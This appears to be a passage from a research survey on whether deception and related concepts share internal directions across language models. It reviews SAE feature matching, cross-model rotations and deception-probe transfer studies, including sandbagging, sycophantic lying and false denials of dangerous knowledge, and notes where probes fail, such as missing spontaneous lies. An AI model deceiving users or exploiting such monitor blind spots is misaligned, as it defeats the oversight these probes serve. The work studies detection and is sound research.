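*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) followed individual latents through Gemma 2. It matched latents from the dictionaries for layers 10, 12 and 20 with those of every later layer, either by pairing the two dictionaries directly or by matching each layer with the next and following the chain of partners. A separate language model then judged whether each starting latent and its final match had similar meanings. Chaining worked for nearby layers, but over longer distances the latents it matched became less similar in meaning, while direct pairing continued to find good matches.

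Chains of matched features drift because each match is only approximate, and the small differences add up. Direct pairing found good matches for features that the chains had lost, so a broken chain doesn't show that a feature has disappeared. However, the agreement may be inflated because the GemmaScope dictionaries all started from the same seed.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) also links latents by cosine similarity, but includes the attention and MLP parts inside each layer. Attention moves information between words, and the MLP processes each word separately. The links form a "flow graph" that shows where a latent first appears, how far it continues and where it ends. Steering several linked latents together can work better than steering one. This is some reason to treat them as a unit, though steering several distinct features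 that push the output the same way would have the same effect.

A tool can also assume the answer. Anthropic's researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024, a kind of SAE that reads several layers at once and describes them all with one list of latent values. It rebuilds the activation at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{x}^{(\ell)} = b^{(\ell)} + z_1 d_1^{(\ell)} + z_2 d_2^{(\ell)} + \dots + z_m d_m^{(\ell)}$$

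In a crosscoder, each latent has the same value $z_i$ at every layer but a separate direction for each layer. If a direction turns steadily over 20 layers, a crosscoder can describe it with one latent, while 20 separate SAEs would describe it with 20. The model is the same in both cases, so we can't determine how many features it has by counting latents.

A better test is whether the directions carry the same information. Suppose a direction at layer 10 represents that the prompt mentions a secret, one at layer 15 that the user is asking about it, and one at layer 20 that the model's answer will mislead the user. All three would be active on stories about people who lie to keep secrets, and removing the first might deactivate the other two. But a prompt that mentions a secret nobody asks about would activate only the first. These are therefore three features in sequence, and only the third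 comes close to filling the role of deception. If no text activated some of the directions without the others, it would be reasonable to call them one feature that changes form across layers.

### Why comparing models requires a map

Separately fine-tuned versions of one model are the easiest to compare, because they usually keep roughly the same axes. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied versions of Qwen2.5 14B trained on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice. Models trained this way also start to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. The team extracted a direction for this behavior from one version. Removing it from other versions, including some trained on different data, greatly reduced their harmful answers.

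So separate training runs can converge on one direction. But these runs all started from the same weights, which may be where the direction came from, so their similarity is weak evidence about models with separate origins. The direction also applies to harmful answers in general, which need not be deceptive.

Models trained from different random starts share no axes, so researchers can't compare their activations entry by entry. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, explain how much of the choice of axes is arbitrary. As with the rotated copy of a model, researchers could rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates and adjust the later layers to keep the outputs the same. If the layers used activations directly, the new coordinates could stretch or skew the space in any reversible way.

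Most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer reads it. If the activations were rotated, reflected or stretched equally in all directions, the later layers could undo the change with a fixed adjustment. They couldn't do this if some directions were stretched more than others, because that would change how much the model rescales each activation. The angles between a model's directions are therefore facts about the model, even though its axes are arbitrary.

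"The same direction" in two models can thus mean only that a map takes one to the other, and a rotation is the natural map to try first. Suppose that two models have two-dimensional activations and these directions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Music | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Deception | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Before any rotation, the cosine between the two deception directions is $1 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 1 = 0$, so they seem unrelated. A quarter turn, which sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, maps weather and music in model A exactly to their counterparts in model B. The same turn maps deception in model A to $(0, 1)$, which has a cosine of 1 with model B's deception direction.

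The match is informative only because the rotation was fitted on weather and music. Any direction can be rotated onto any other, so a rotation fitted on deception alone would give a cosine of 1 for any pair of models. A rotation fitted on other concepts can fail to align the deception directions. If model B's direction for deception had been $(1, 0)$, the rotation would have fitted weather and music just as well, but the cosine for deception would have been 0.

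In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a map that can also stretch and skew the space can perfectly match almost any 4,000 pairs of directions, even random ones. Researchers therefore have to fit the map on many concepts and test it on others.

### How much the geometry agrees

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan and colleagues looked for shared geometry between different models' dictionaries. They paired each latent in one model's dictionary with the latent in the other's that had the most similar activity on the same text. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, had no top word in common, or shared a latent with another pair. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

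They compared the directions of these pairs with two measures. The first finds combinations of dimensions along which the two sets line up, and allows stretching. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, it gave 0.70, against 0.009 when the latents were paired at random. The second tests whether latents far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. It gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. The directions therefore matched well under a flexible map, but the distances between them matched much less.

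Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents by subject. Latents for emotions scored 0.83 between two Pythia models and 0.60 between two generations of Gemma, compared with 0.15 and 0.12 for shuffled pairs. Latents for countries matched well in the Pythia models, but their score in the Gemma models wasn't clearly better than chance. The team formed these groups from keywords such as "rage", so the results concern the subjects of the text a model processes. The models in each comparison also came from closely related families.

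*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach, training one dictionary for four models from different developers, each with about a billion weights. Each model has its own encoder and its own set of directions, but all four share the same latents. About half the time during training, the method selected which latents to use by combining votes from all four models. Otherwise it used only one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary would also work when only one model is available.

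The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Its latents' activity was also 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as that of latents matched after separate training. This is partly because the team rewarded the dictionary for reconstructing one model's activations from another's latent values. They caution that this training may explain some of their measurements, and claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested. But if the four models had little in common, the gap between the shared and separate dictionaries would probably have been much larger than three percentage points.

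With a shared dictionary, "deception" could refer to the same numbered latent in all four models. But that latent would still have a different direction in each model, and its number would come from a single training run of the dictionary.

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used a map to transfer labels from a familiar model to an unfamiliar one. The labels came from a GemmaScope dictionary for Gemma 2. They ran the same 500,000 text samples through Gemma 2 and another model, then fitted the map between the two sets of activations. They compared five kinds of map, and a rotation worked best for finding and steering concepts.

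One demonstration combined several Gemma latents about secrets and deception and transferred the combination to Llama 3.1 8B. The combination pointed to two units in layer 12 that respond to related text. In the chat version of the same model, steering along the transferred direction produced more text about the theme. This is good evidence that the two models represent a similar subject in corresponding places. But a model can write about secrets without concealing anything, so the demonstration doesn't show that the models deceive in corresponding ways.

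### Directions defined by their effects

Murphy and Brostow compared what directions do to a model's output. For each word and layer, they estimated how a small change in the activation would affect the word's score at the end of the model, and averaged this over many passages. The result is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to write that word, immediately or later in the text. If $u$ is the direction for the word at the output and $J_\ell$ describes the average effect of changes at layer $\ell$ on the last layer, the direction at layer $\ell$ is

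$$v_\ell = J_\ell^{\top} u$$

This definition also lets us group directions from different layers by their effect. The direction for "dog" may change from layer to layer, but at each layer it's the one that makes the model more likely to write "dog".

Across 23 language models from five families, Murphy and Brostow checked whether words with similar directions in one model also had similar directions in the others. The average agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is the same pattern, rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Some of this agreement comes from the output vocabulary alone. It was 0.64 when they used only the final word directions and ignored the layers in between, and 0.57 when they reset the layers to random values.

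They then fitted rotations between pairs of models on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 words that shared no stem with the first set. A direction that makes a model more likely to write "dog" should also favor "puppy" over "carburetor", so they compared these side effects across about 2,500 other words. In the middle layers, the side effects of a direction carried from one model to another had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own direction for the same word. The best linear map reached 0.85, and a rotation fitted on wrongly paired words gave a correlation no higher than zero.

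Averaged over layers, the rotation did about 92% as well as the best linear map. This figure compares the two maps and doesn't measure how much of a direction's effect survives the move or how much of the two models is the same. When each model used its own direction for a word, the side effects correlated at only about 0.45 across models. The models seem to share much of their geometry but differ in the details of how they use it.

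Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only version of Llama and rotated it into a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added it to the part of the network that processes a photo of a dog, the model answered that the photo showed an elephant. They had derived the rotation from other words, so this result is hard to explain unless the two models share some structure.

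The method is limited for value terms, however, because the direction for the word "deceptive" makes a model write "deceptive". An honest model summarizing a fraud trial should write that word often, and a model deceiving its user should avoid it. Even if every word direction matched perfectly across models, that would not show whether the models share whatever leads them to deceive.

### Deception directions in different models

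Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested directly whether a deception probe works in another family of models. Instead of fitting a map, Nyoma gave each model the same 48 neutral prompts and described any other activation by its cosine similarity to the activations on those prompts:

$$r(a) = \big(\cos(a, p_1), \cos(a, p_2), \dots, \cos(a, p_{48})\big)$$

Each model's activations thus become lists of 48 numbers whose entries correspond across models. Rotating a model's activation space rotates $a$ and the $p_i$ together, so the list stays the same.

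The test used 24 facts and three models from different families, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B. In the honest condition, a model answered a direct question. In the other, it played a fiction game that required it to stay in character and give a false answer. A probe trained on one model's lists detected another model's false answers with an average AUROC of 0.933, and the score was at least 0.87 for all six combinations of training and test model. Nyoma also tried a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. When a probe trained on one game and one model was tested on the other game and another model, the average AUROC was 0.821.

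The first result has a serious weakness because the fiction prompts were longer than the honest ones. Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts with neutral filler and repeated the test. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but the results involving Phi-3 fell sharply or reversed. The probe trained on Qwen fell from 0.96 to nearly 0 on Phi-3, which means it ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma found that Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler but left the case unresolved. Whatever the reason, adding filler before a question wouldn't reverse a feature that tracked only deception.

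Even where a probe transfers, it may be detecting the instructions rather than the deception. Both games ask for a false statement, and the honest prompts don't. Within Qwen, a probe trained on English lies was perfectly accurate on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German ones, even with prompts of equal length. The probe therefore doesn't depend on particular English words, but it could still be detecting the instruction to say something false, which has the same meaning in every language.

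A steering test supports this doubt. Nyoma took the average difference between Qwen's activations for lies and for honest answers, and added this direction while the model answered eight questions it normally gets right. Adding it never produced a plausible false answer. At high strength the answers were nonsense, such as "Harmony" for Mercury, and at moderate strength the model answered that it wasn't sure. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying didn't restore the true answer in any of eight attempts. This direction is therefore a sign of instructed lying in Qwen, but Nyoma found no evidence that it causes the lies.

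Nyoma also measured a property that needs no common axes. A prompt gives one activation for each token, and together these form a table. The *residual rank* is the share of the table's structure that its eight largest components leave out:

$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots}$$

Here the $\sigma_i$ are the sizes of the components, from largest to smallest. Nyoma trained GPT-2 to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and trained a second copy only on the wrong answers. The two models gave the same wrong answers, but residual rank was more than twice as high in the one also trained on correct answers. Nyoma interprets this as a conflict between the model's knowledge and its output.

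The trigger is another possible explanation, because it appeared only in the prompts for the first model and made them longer. Residual rank rises with length, and a prompt of eight tokens or fewer always scores 0 because it has no components beyond the eighth. In a later test on Qwen with prompts of equal length, lies still scored higher than honest answers. But the filler used to equalize the prompts was one repeated word, which adds length without much variety. The measure also has no common scale across models. Honest answers from Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.198, higher than the average for GPT-2's lies.

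In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used one method to build a separate direction in each of four larger models. They studied lies that the models had produced themselves. To build what they call the knowledge direction, they took 60 questions that a model can answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same reply, a claim not to know, after every question. This reply is false only for the first set, so subtracting the average activation for the second set from the average for the first gives a direction for denying something the model knows.

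A second recipe asks the model to play deceptive and honest characters, and subtracts the average activation for the honest ones from the average for the deceptive ones. These are the average AUROC scores at each model's middle layer, over the sets of lies available for that model:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.515 | 0.546 |
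| Character direction | 0.899 | 0.762 | 0.900 | 0.441 |

Both recipes worked on Llama and Mistral, only the second worked on Gemma, and neither worked on Qwen. On one set of instructed lies, Gemma's knowledge direction scored 0.277, well below chance, so it carried information about those lies but with the opposite sign to the one the recipe predicts.

These differences don't establish that Gemma and Llama deceive through different features, because the recipes may not find the right feature in either model. A text classifier could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the knowledge direction may partly reflect the type of question. The character direction often responds to wording. When Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest answers from Llama that all read "I do not know the answer," the character direction scored 0.721, within the range for random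 directions, and the knowledge direction scored 0.793, a little above that range.

Some of the disagreement between models may also come from the choice of layer. The team chose the middle layer in advance. At about 71% of Qwen's depth, the character direction scored 0.852 on a related measure, compared with 0.453 at the middle layer. But they chose this deeper layer after seeing results from 16 depths, so the finding needs a test on new data. If it holds up, testing at the middle layer caused part of Qwen's failure.

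The two studies support different conclusions partly because they tested different things. Nyoma tested whether a probe could recognize another model's activations, and it often could, though the models were small and the lies very uniform. Al Zami and colleagues tested whether their recipes could pick out lies in varied situations. Even within one model, the recipes often picked out something else. A feature that "deception" refers to in every model would have to pass both kinds of test.

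### An older dispute about shared concepts

Philosophers argued about how to compare networks long before language models existed. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in the space of a network's activations. Two people would then have similar concepts of a dog if their brains represent dogs at similar positions. In *Holism* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions in different spaces can't be similar unless the spaces have the same dimensions. To say that a dimension in one brain is the same as one in another, we already need to know when two brains represent the same thing, which the theory was supposed to explain.

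In *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared networks without having to match the dimensions of one to those of another. They gave two networks the same inputs, measured the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and checked whether the two lists of distances were correlated. For example, if the distances between the activations for three inputs are 3, 4 and 5 in one network and 6, 8 and 10 in the other, the correlation is perfect, even if the first network has ten neurons and the second has a thousand.

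Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify colors, varying how they encoded the colors and how many neurons the networks had. Networks that learned the task well tended to arrange the colors in similar ways. Churchland used their work in his reply to Fodor and Lepore. Lan and colleagues' second measure also compares arrangements, but of latents instead of inputs.

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) applies the dispute to language models. Holism is the view that words get their meanings partly from their relations to other words. Fodor and Lepore argue that two words can be close in one space and far apart in another, so we need a reason to prefer one space or a way to compare the two. Grindrod answers that no single space defines a word's meaning. Each space represents a network of relations between words, and a word is represented similarly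 in two spaces to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbors in both.

One possible objection to this view is that if an SAE breaks the activation for "king" into latents for male, royal and leader, perhaps the meaning consists of those parts and not of relations to "queen" and "prince". Grindrod replies that an SAE's ability to rebuild an activation from parts doesn't make them parts of its meaning. If we printed every English word on a separate sheet and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable, and we could rebuild many words from them. But we would learn only about the font from the strips, not about what the words mean.

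To apply Grindrod's approach to deception, we would check whether the directions closest to "deception" in Gemma, perhaps those for betrayal, secrecy and fraud, correspond to its neighbors in Llama. If they do, the two models represent the concept in the same way, even if the directions themselves differ. The similarity would be a matter of degree and would depend on which other concepts we include. For example, we might find close agreement using concepts from crime novels but not using concepts from office emails.

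### One referent or one structure

Shared geometry solves one problem for the identity claim. A defender who says that "deception" refers to one feature in Llama and another in Gemma has only a list, with no rule for extending it to a new model. A map between the models' representations could supply that rule. Researchers would fit the map between Llama and the new model using thousands of ordinary words, then apply it to Llama's deception direction to predict the corresponding direction in the new model before studying any of that model's lies.

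The entries would still be different directions, but if the map works, "deception" could name a position in a pattern that all the models share. A different direction would occupy that position in each model. The term "home note" works the same way in music. It has one meaning in both C major and G major because it names a position in a pattern of intervals, which is occupied by C in the first key and G in the second.

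Structure alone may not be enough to identify which direction is which. If a model's directions for honesty and deception were mirror images, with everything else equally far from both, swapping them would leave every distance unchanged, and we couldn't tell them apart by comparing distances. Researchers avoid this problem by matching the models on texts or words whose meanings they know, so the comparison also relies on how the directions connect to the world outside the model.

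A model that never lies can still represent deception as a subject, and its representation might have the same neighbors as that of a model that lies constantly. A shared position among concepts can therefore show that two models have the same concept of deception, but not that the same thing happens in them when they deceive. Murphy and Brostow's word directions come closer to showing this because they include effects on the output. If a rotation mapped a deception direction from one model to another along with all its causes and effects, the two models would differ only as a steel corkscrew differs from an aluminum one, and there would be no multiple realization.

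Researchers could test this for deception by combining existing methods. They would fit a rotation between two independently trained models using words unrelated to lying, then use it to transfer a direction that both separates lies from honest answers in the first model and changes whether that model lies. In the second model, the transferred direction should separate honest answers from lies the model wasn't told to tell, and removing it should make the model more honest. Nyoma's probe passed a weaker version of the detection test, but the direction from Qwen failed to control lying even in Qwen.

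## Detection studies of deception and helpfulness

People call many behaviors deceptive, such as lying on instruction, agreeing with a user who is wrong or leaving out an awkward fact. A model might produce each of these through a different feature. Llama, for example, would then have no single deception direction that researchers could transfer to Gemma, though researchers who compare models mostly assume that one exists.

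To test whether different kinds of deception have something in common, researchers train a probe on one kind and apply it unchanged to another. They compare its AUROC on the second kind with that of a probe trained directly on that kind. If the scores are close, one direction can detect something the two kinds share. If the transferred probe does no better than chance, what it learned does not help detect the second kind.

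### Types of truth and types of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They began with true and false statements of five types: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical (if *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, then *a* equals *c*), fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical (a certain action is wrong). They wrote the statements into the model's side of a conversation, so the model didn't generate any of them itself.

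They built two more sets to capture lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user who favored a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. The matching honest example used the same question and biography, but the user favored the model's original answer.

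For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and paired this instruction with true and false statements. They labeled the true statements as lies because a user who gives this instruction expects falsehoods.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Probes trained on one type of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which is worse than chance. Yet when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds together, it did about as well on each as the best separate probe. They conclude that the model contains some truth directions that are useful for nearly every kind of case and others that are useful for only one.

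Neither set of lies is a clear case of deception. Learning that a physics professor disagrees with it gives a model some reason to change its answer. Llama changed its answer less often when it had been more confident, as someone weighing evidence would. If it came to treat the expert's answer as correct, the truth probes correctly did not flag a lie. In the other set, the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so it is hard to see whom either kind of statement deceives. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence against a single deception feature than they first appear.

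### What failed transfer leaves open

A probe can fail on a new kind of lie even if the model has a direction that works for both kinds. Suppose that activations have two dimensions. Lies of the first kind differ from honest answers by $(1, 3)$ on average, and lies of the second kind by $(1, -1)$. A simple probe that learns the average difference for the first kind reads along $(1, 3)$. Lies of the second kind change its reading by

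$$1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot (-1) = -2$$

so the probe ranks them as more honest than honest answers. Reading along $(1, 0)$ would have detected both kinds, but the second dimension was the stronger clue in the training examples.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on deception in role-play by Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and searched for a small subset that would transfer better, still fitting the probe's weights on role-play alone. With about 15 directions, the scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832, close to those of probes trained on these other kinds of deception (0.936 and 0.869).

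The role-play activations therefore contained clues that would have transferred, and the ordinary probe had relied on others. But the search used labeled examples of the new kinds to choose the directions, so its scores are upper limits. Across three tests, only five directions appeared in more than one chosen subset. We would expect more overlap if a single feature accounted for the results.

Yoo and Skapars also had a language model choose directions by reading the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest along each one. The model had no access to the other kinds of deception. Its choices raised the score for insider trading to 0.881, which was much of the possible improvement, and the score for underperformance to 0.662, which was little of it.

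Success with joint training is also ambiguous, because a probe can detect two kinds of lie that share no feature. If one kind changes only the first dimension and the other changes only the second, a probe that reads along $(1, 1)$ will detect both. Its direction is a sum of separate features, much like the list of realizers that Kim considered for pain. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a sum.

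Leaving one kind of lie out of the joint training and then testing the probe on it could show whether the probe uses a feature common to all lies or a sum of features for particular kinds. A common feature should detect the new kind, while a sum of features for the old kinds probably would not. In the main test, the joint probe had trained on every kind of case used to score it.

### When two probes agree

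The cosine between two probes can also understate how similar they are. A model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ying and colleagues' data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. Two probes can differ in the thousands of remaining dimensions with little effect on their scores.

They therefore used a version of the cosine that gives more weight to dimensions along which the activations vary:

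$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair varies together. For example, two probes that read along $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ have an ordinary cosine of $(1 - 4)/5 = -0.6$. If the two dimensions vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, the weighted cosine is $(100 - 4)/(100 + 4) \approx 0.92$, so the probes give nearly the same readings despite their negative ordinary cosine.

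Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The high figure is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is mathematically the correlation between two probes' readings on the test data, and a probe whose readings closely follow those of an accurate probe will usually be accurate too. Still, the result shows that a low ordinary cosine alone is not enough to conclude that a model has two features.

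### General and specific directions

To separate general directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the kinds of case, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing several directions shared by all or some of the kinds, they trained probes on one kind at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own kind but close to chance on the others.

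They also found directions of intermediate generality by erasing the information that identifies one type of truth. Probes trained on the other types still worked on those types, but they transferred to fewer kinds of case than before. The types seem to share overlapping sets of directions.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the team tested whether these directions affect what the model says. For 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same sort, such as another person's name. They measured the change in

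$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

when they steered along each direction. Directions specific to one kind of case raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These are small effects. A rise of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 1.05. Steering had almost no effect on questions where the model had favored the wrong answer to begin with, so it mainly made the model more confident of answers it already had right.

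Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring but play no part in producing truthful answers. However, the test favored most of the specific directions, because they came from factual statements and every question was about a fact. The general direction also reflected sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. A fair comparison would also require steering the model in situations where it might flatter a user.

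The relation between kinds of lying can also change during training. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four of the types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the 70B model, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the team used a stronger penalty on large probe weights. Chat training may therefore separate sycophantic lying from other falsehoods, although 0.74 is a weak score even for the base models.

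### Probes that detect the instruction

A probe can score highly by detecting something other than deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 in four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions after being instructed either to be honest or to give deliberately false answers. But in 29 to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the model answered correctly despite the instruction.

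When a model is told to lie but answers correctly, a probe that detected false answers should treat the answer like an honest one. In the 4-billion-parameter model, however, the probe's score was 0.998 for real lies and 0.999 for these correct answers. In the largest model, the scores were 1.000 and 0.998. According to the study, the probe therefore more likely detects the instruction to lie than an intention to deceive.

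The study does rule out one other explanation, that the probe measures how uncertain the model is about its next word. Correcting for this uncertainty lowered the scores by no more than 0.004.

The same study tested transfer between three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, deception by a character in a role-play, and answers that contradict what the model otherwise seems to believe. These are the scores for the largest model:

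| Trained on | Factual questions | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Transfer was better in some smaller models. At 4 billion parameters, the role-play probe scored 0.87 on factual questions and 0.85 on contradicted beliefs.

Since each probe read the layer that worked best for its own kind of deception, some failures might come from reading the wrong layer. The study checked this in the two largest models by comparing three probes:

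1. The original probe at its original layer.
2. The same probe applied to the layer that is best for the new kind of deception.
3. A new probe, trained on the original kind at that second layer.

The third probe's average score was slightly lower than the first's, at 0.663 against 0.711 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.574 against 0.602 in the largest. If the choice of layer were the main problem, the third probe should have done much better. The study concludes that the model represents the kinds of deception differently.

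However, these figures don't agree with the study's own transfer results. The first probe's scores should equal the average of the scores between different kinds, but those averages are 0.575 and 0.418. If the lower figures are right, moving to the better layer improved transfer by about 0.09 and 0.16. Either way, the retrained probes still score far below the near-perfect results within each kind, so mismatched layers explain at most part of the poor transfer.

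The test also can't rule out that a probe failed because it was trained on too narrow a set of examples. When the largest model had to write in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, the factual-question probe fell to an average of 0.485. In a second experiment, a probe also trained on four of the styles scored 0.983 on the other four. The study attributes this recovery to the broader training. But the probe without that extra training scored 0.921 on the same four styles in the second experiment, apparently because it read layer 34 instead of layer 27, so much of the recovery may have come from the change of layer. Either way, the information was in the model when the first probe failed.

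The paper's claim to have rejected a single deception direction rests partly on comparing a probe limited to the direction along which activations vary most, which scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with one that used five such directions, which scored above 0.90. But the ordinary probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998. A single direction therefore separates the examples within one dataset, though it isn't the one along which activations vary most. The failures of transfer are better evidence against a direction for all deception.

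### Spontaneous lies, omissions and denials

Deployed models are seldom instructed to lie, so it matters whether instructed deception resembles spontaneous deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and a user then asked about the fact. Prompts in the instructed set included an instruction to be honest, to fabricate something or to omit something. Those in the spontaneous set contained only an incentive to mislead, and another language model judged the answers to them.

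Luikham found that the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best score for a probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 0.918. The probes seem to detect something that the two settings share, though other things also affect their readings.

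Transfer was less symmetric when the probe had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. When trained on spontaneous examples, it correctly classified all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. When trained on instructed examples, it correctly classified nearly all the honest answers but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, mostly misclassifying spontaneous deception as honesty. A monitor trained on instructed lies may therefore miss spontaneous ones.

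Steering was more effective with the instructed directions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average fabrication score in spontaneous scenarios was 6.2. Adding the instructed direction raised it to 84.8, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to only 45.9. Subtracting a direction from one setting also reduced fabrication in the other. When the prompt told the model to fabricate, subtracting the spontaneous direction lowered the score from 92.8 to 37.8.

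The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer, but a probe for spontaneous deception scored only 0.604 there. So a position where a deception probe works poorly may still be a good one for finding a direction that controls deception. Luikham studied one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

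In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes for Mistral Small 3.1 24B on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of the three, and tested them on four other kinds of deception. In one test, the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, for example that it was human. In another, it falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous.

An ordinary probe did fairly well on the first of these tests, scoring 0.76 at an early layer and 0.84 at a later one. On the denials of dangerous knowledge, it scored 0.14 and 0.13. A separate probe, trained on such denials and applied after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive, scored about 0.94. The model therefore contained information that distinguished the lies, but the first probe's output was nearly the reverse of the correct classification.

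Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication and a false denial in opposite ways. Alternatively, the probe may have learned to respond to confident, detailed claims, which a denial of knowledge doesn't contain. The researchers acknowledge that the large difference between their training and test examples probably contributed to the result.

No single type of lie was the best training data for every test. Training on a mixture of types was never the best, and at the early layer it was the worst on average. Ying and colleagues succeeded with joint training, but their probe, unlike this one, was trained on the kinds of case in the test. The mixture's poor performance is what we would expect if joint probes add up features for particular kinds of lie, but it isn't conclusive, because the training and test examples also differed in subject, wording and setting.

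No single layer was best, either. The later layer helped detect lies about the model's identity, while the early one did better when the prompt pressured the model to assist with harm. In Gemma 2 27B, using SAE latents instead of activations made little difference overall.

### What studies close to helpfulness measure

Researchers have mostly studied properties close to helpfulness rather than helpfulness itself. One method produces what Chen and colleagues (2025) called persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a personality trait, uses contrasting prompts to get answers with and without the trait, and takes a direction from the difference in activations.

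Chen and colleagues studied sycophancy, among other traits. The sycophancy direction measures a tendency to please the user, which can look like helpfulness but often works against it. For example, telling a student that a wrong proof is correct may please the student but leaves the error uncorrected. Researchers could presumably use the same method with a description of helpfulness, but the resulting direction would represent whatever that description brings out in the model, which might be a friendly tone or long answers.

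Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the character that a chatbot adopts by default. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play up to 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and for the model's ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is the difference

$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{default}} - \bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$$

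where $\bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over roles that the model fully adopted.

This direction is similar to the one along which the roles differ most. In all three models, fantastical characters were at one end of that direction, and roles such as reviewer or analyst were at the other, close to the default assistant. The order of the roles along it was very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The next directions matched less well across models, and the third in Gemma was almost unrelated to the third in the other two.

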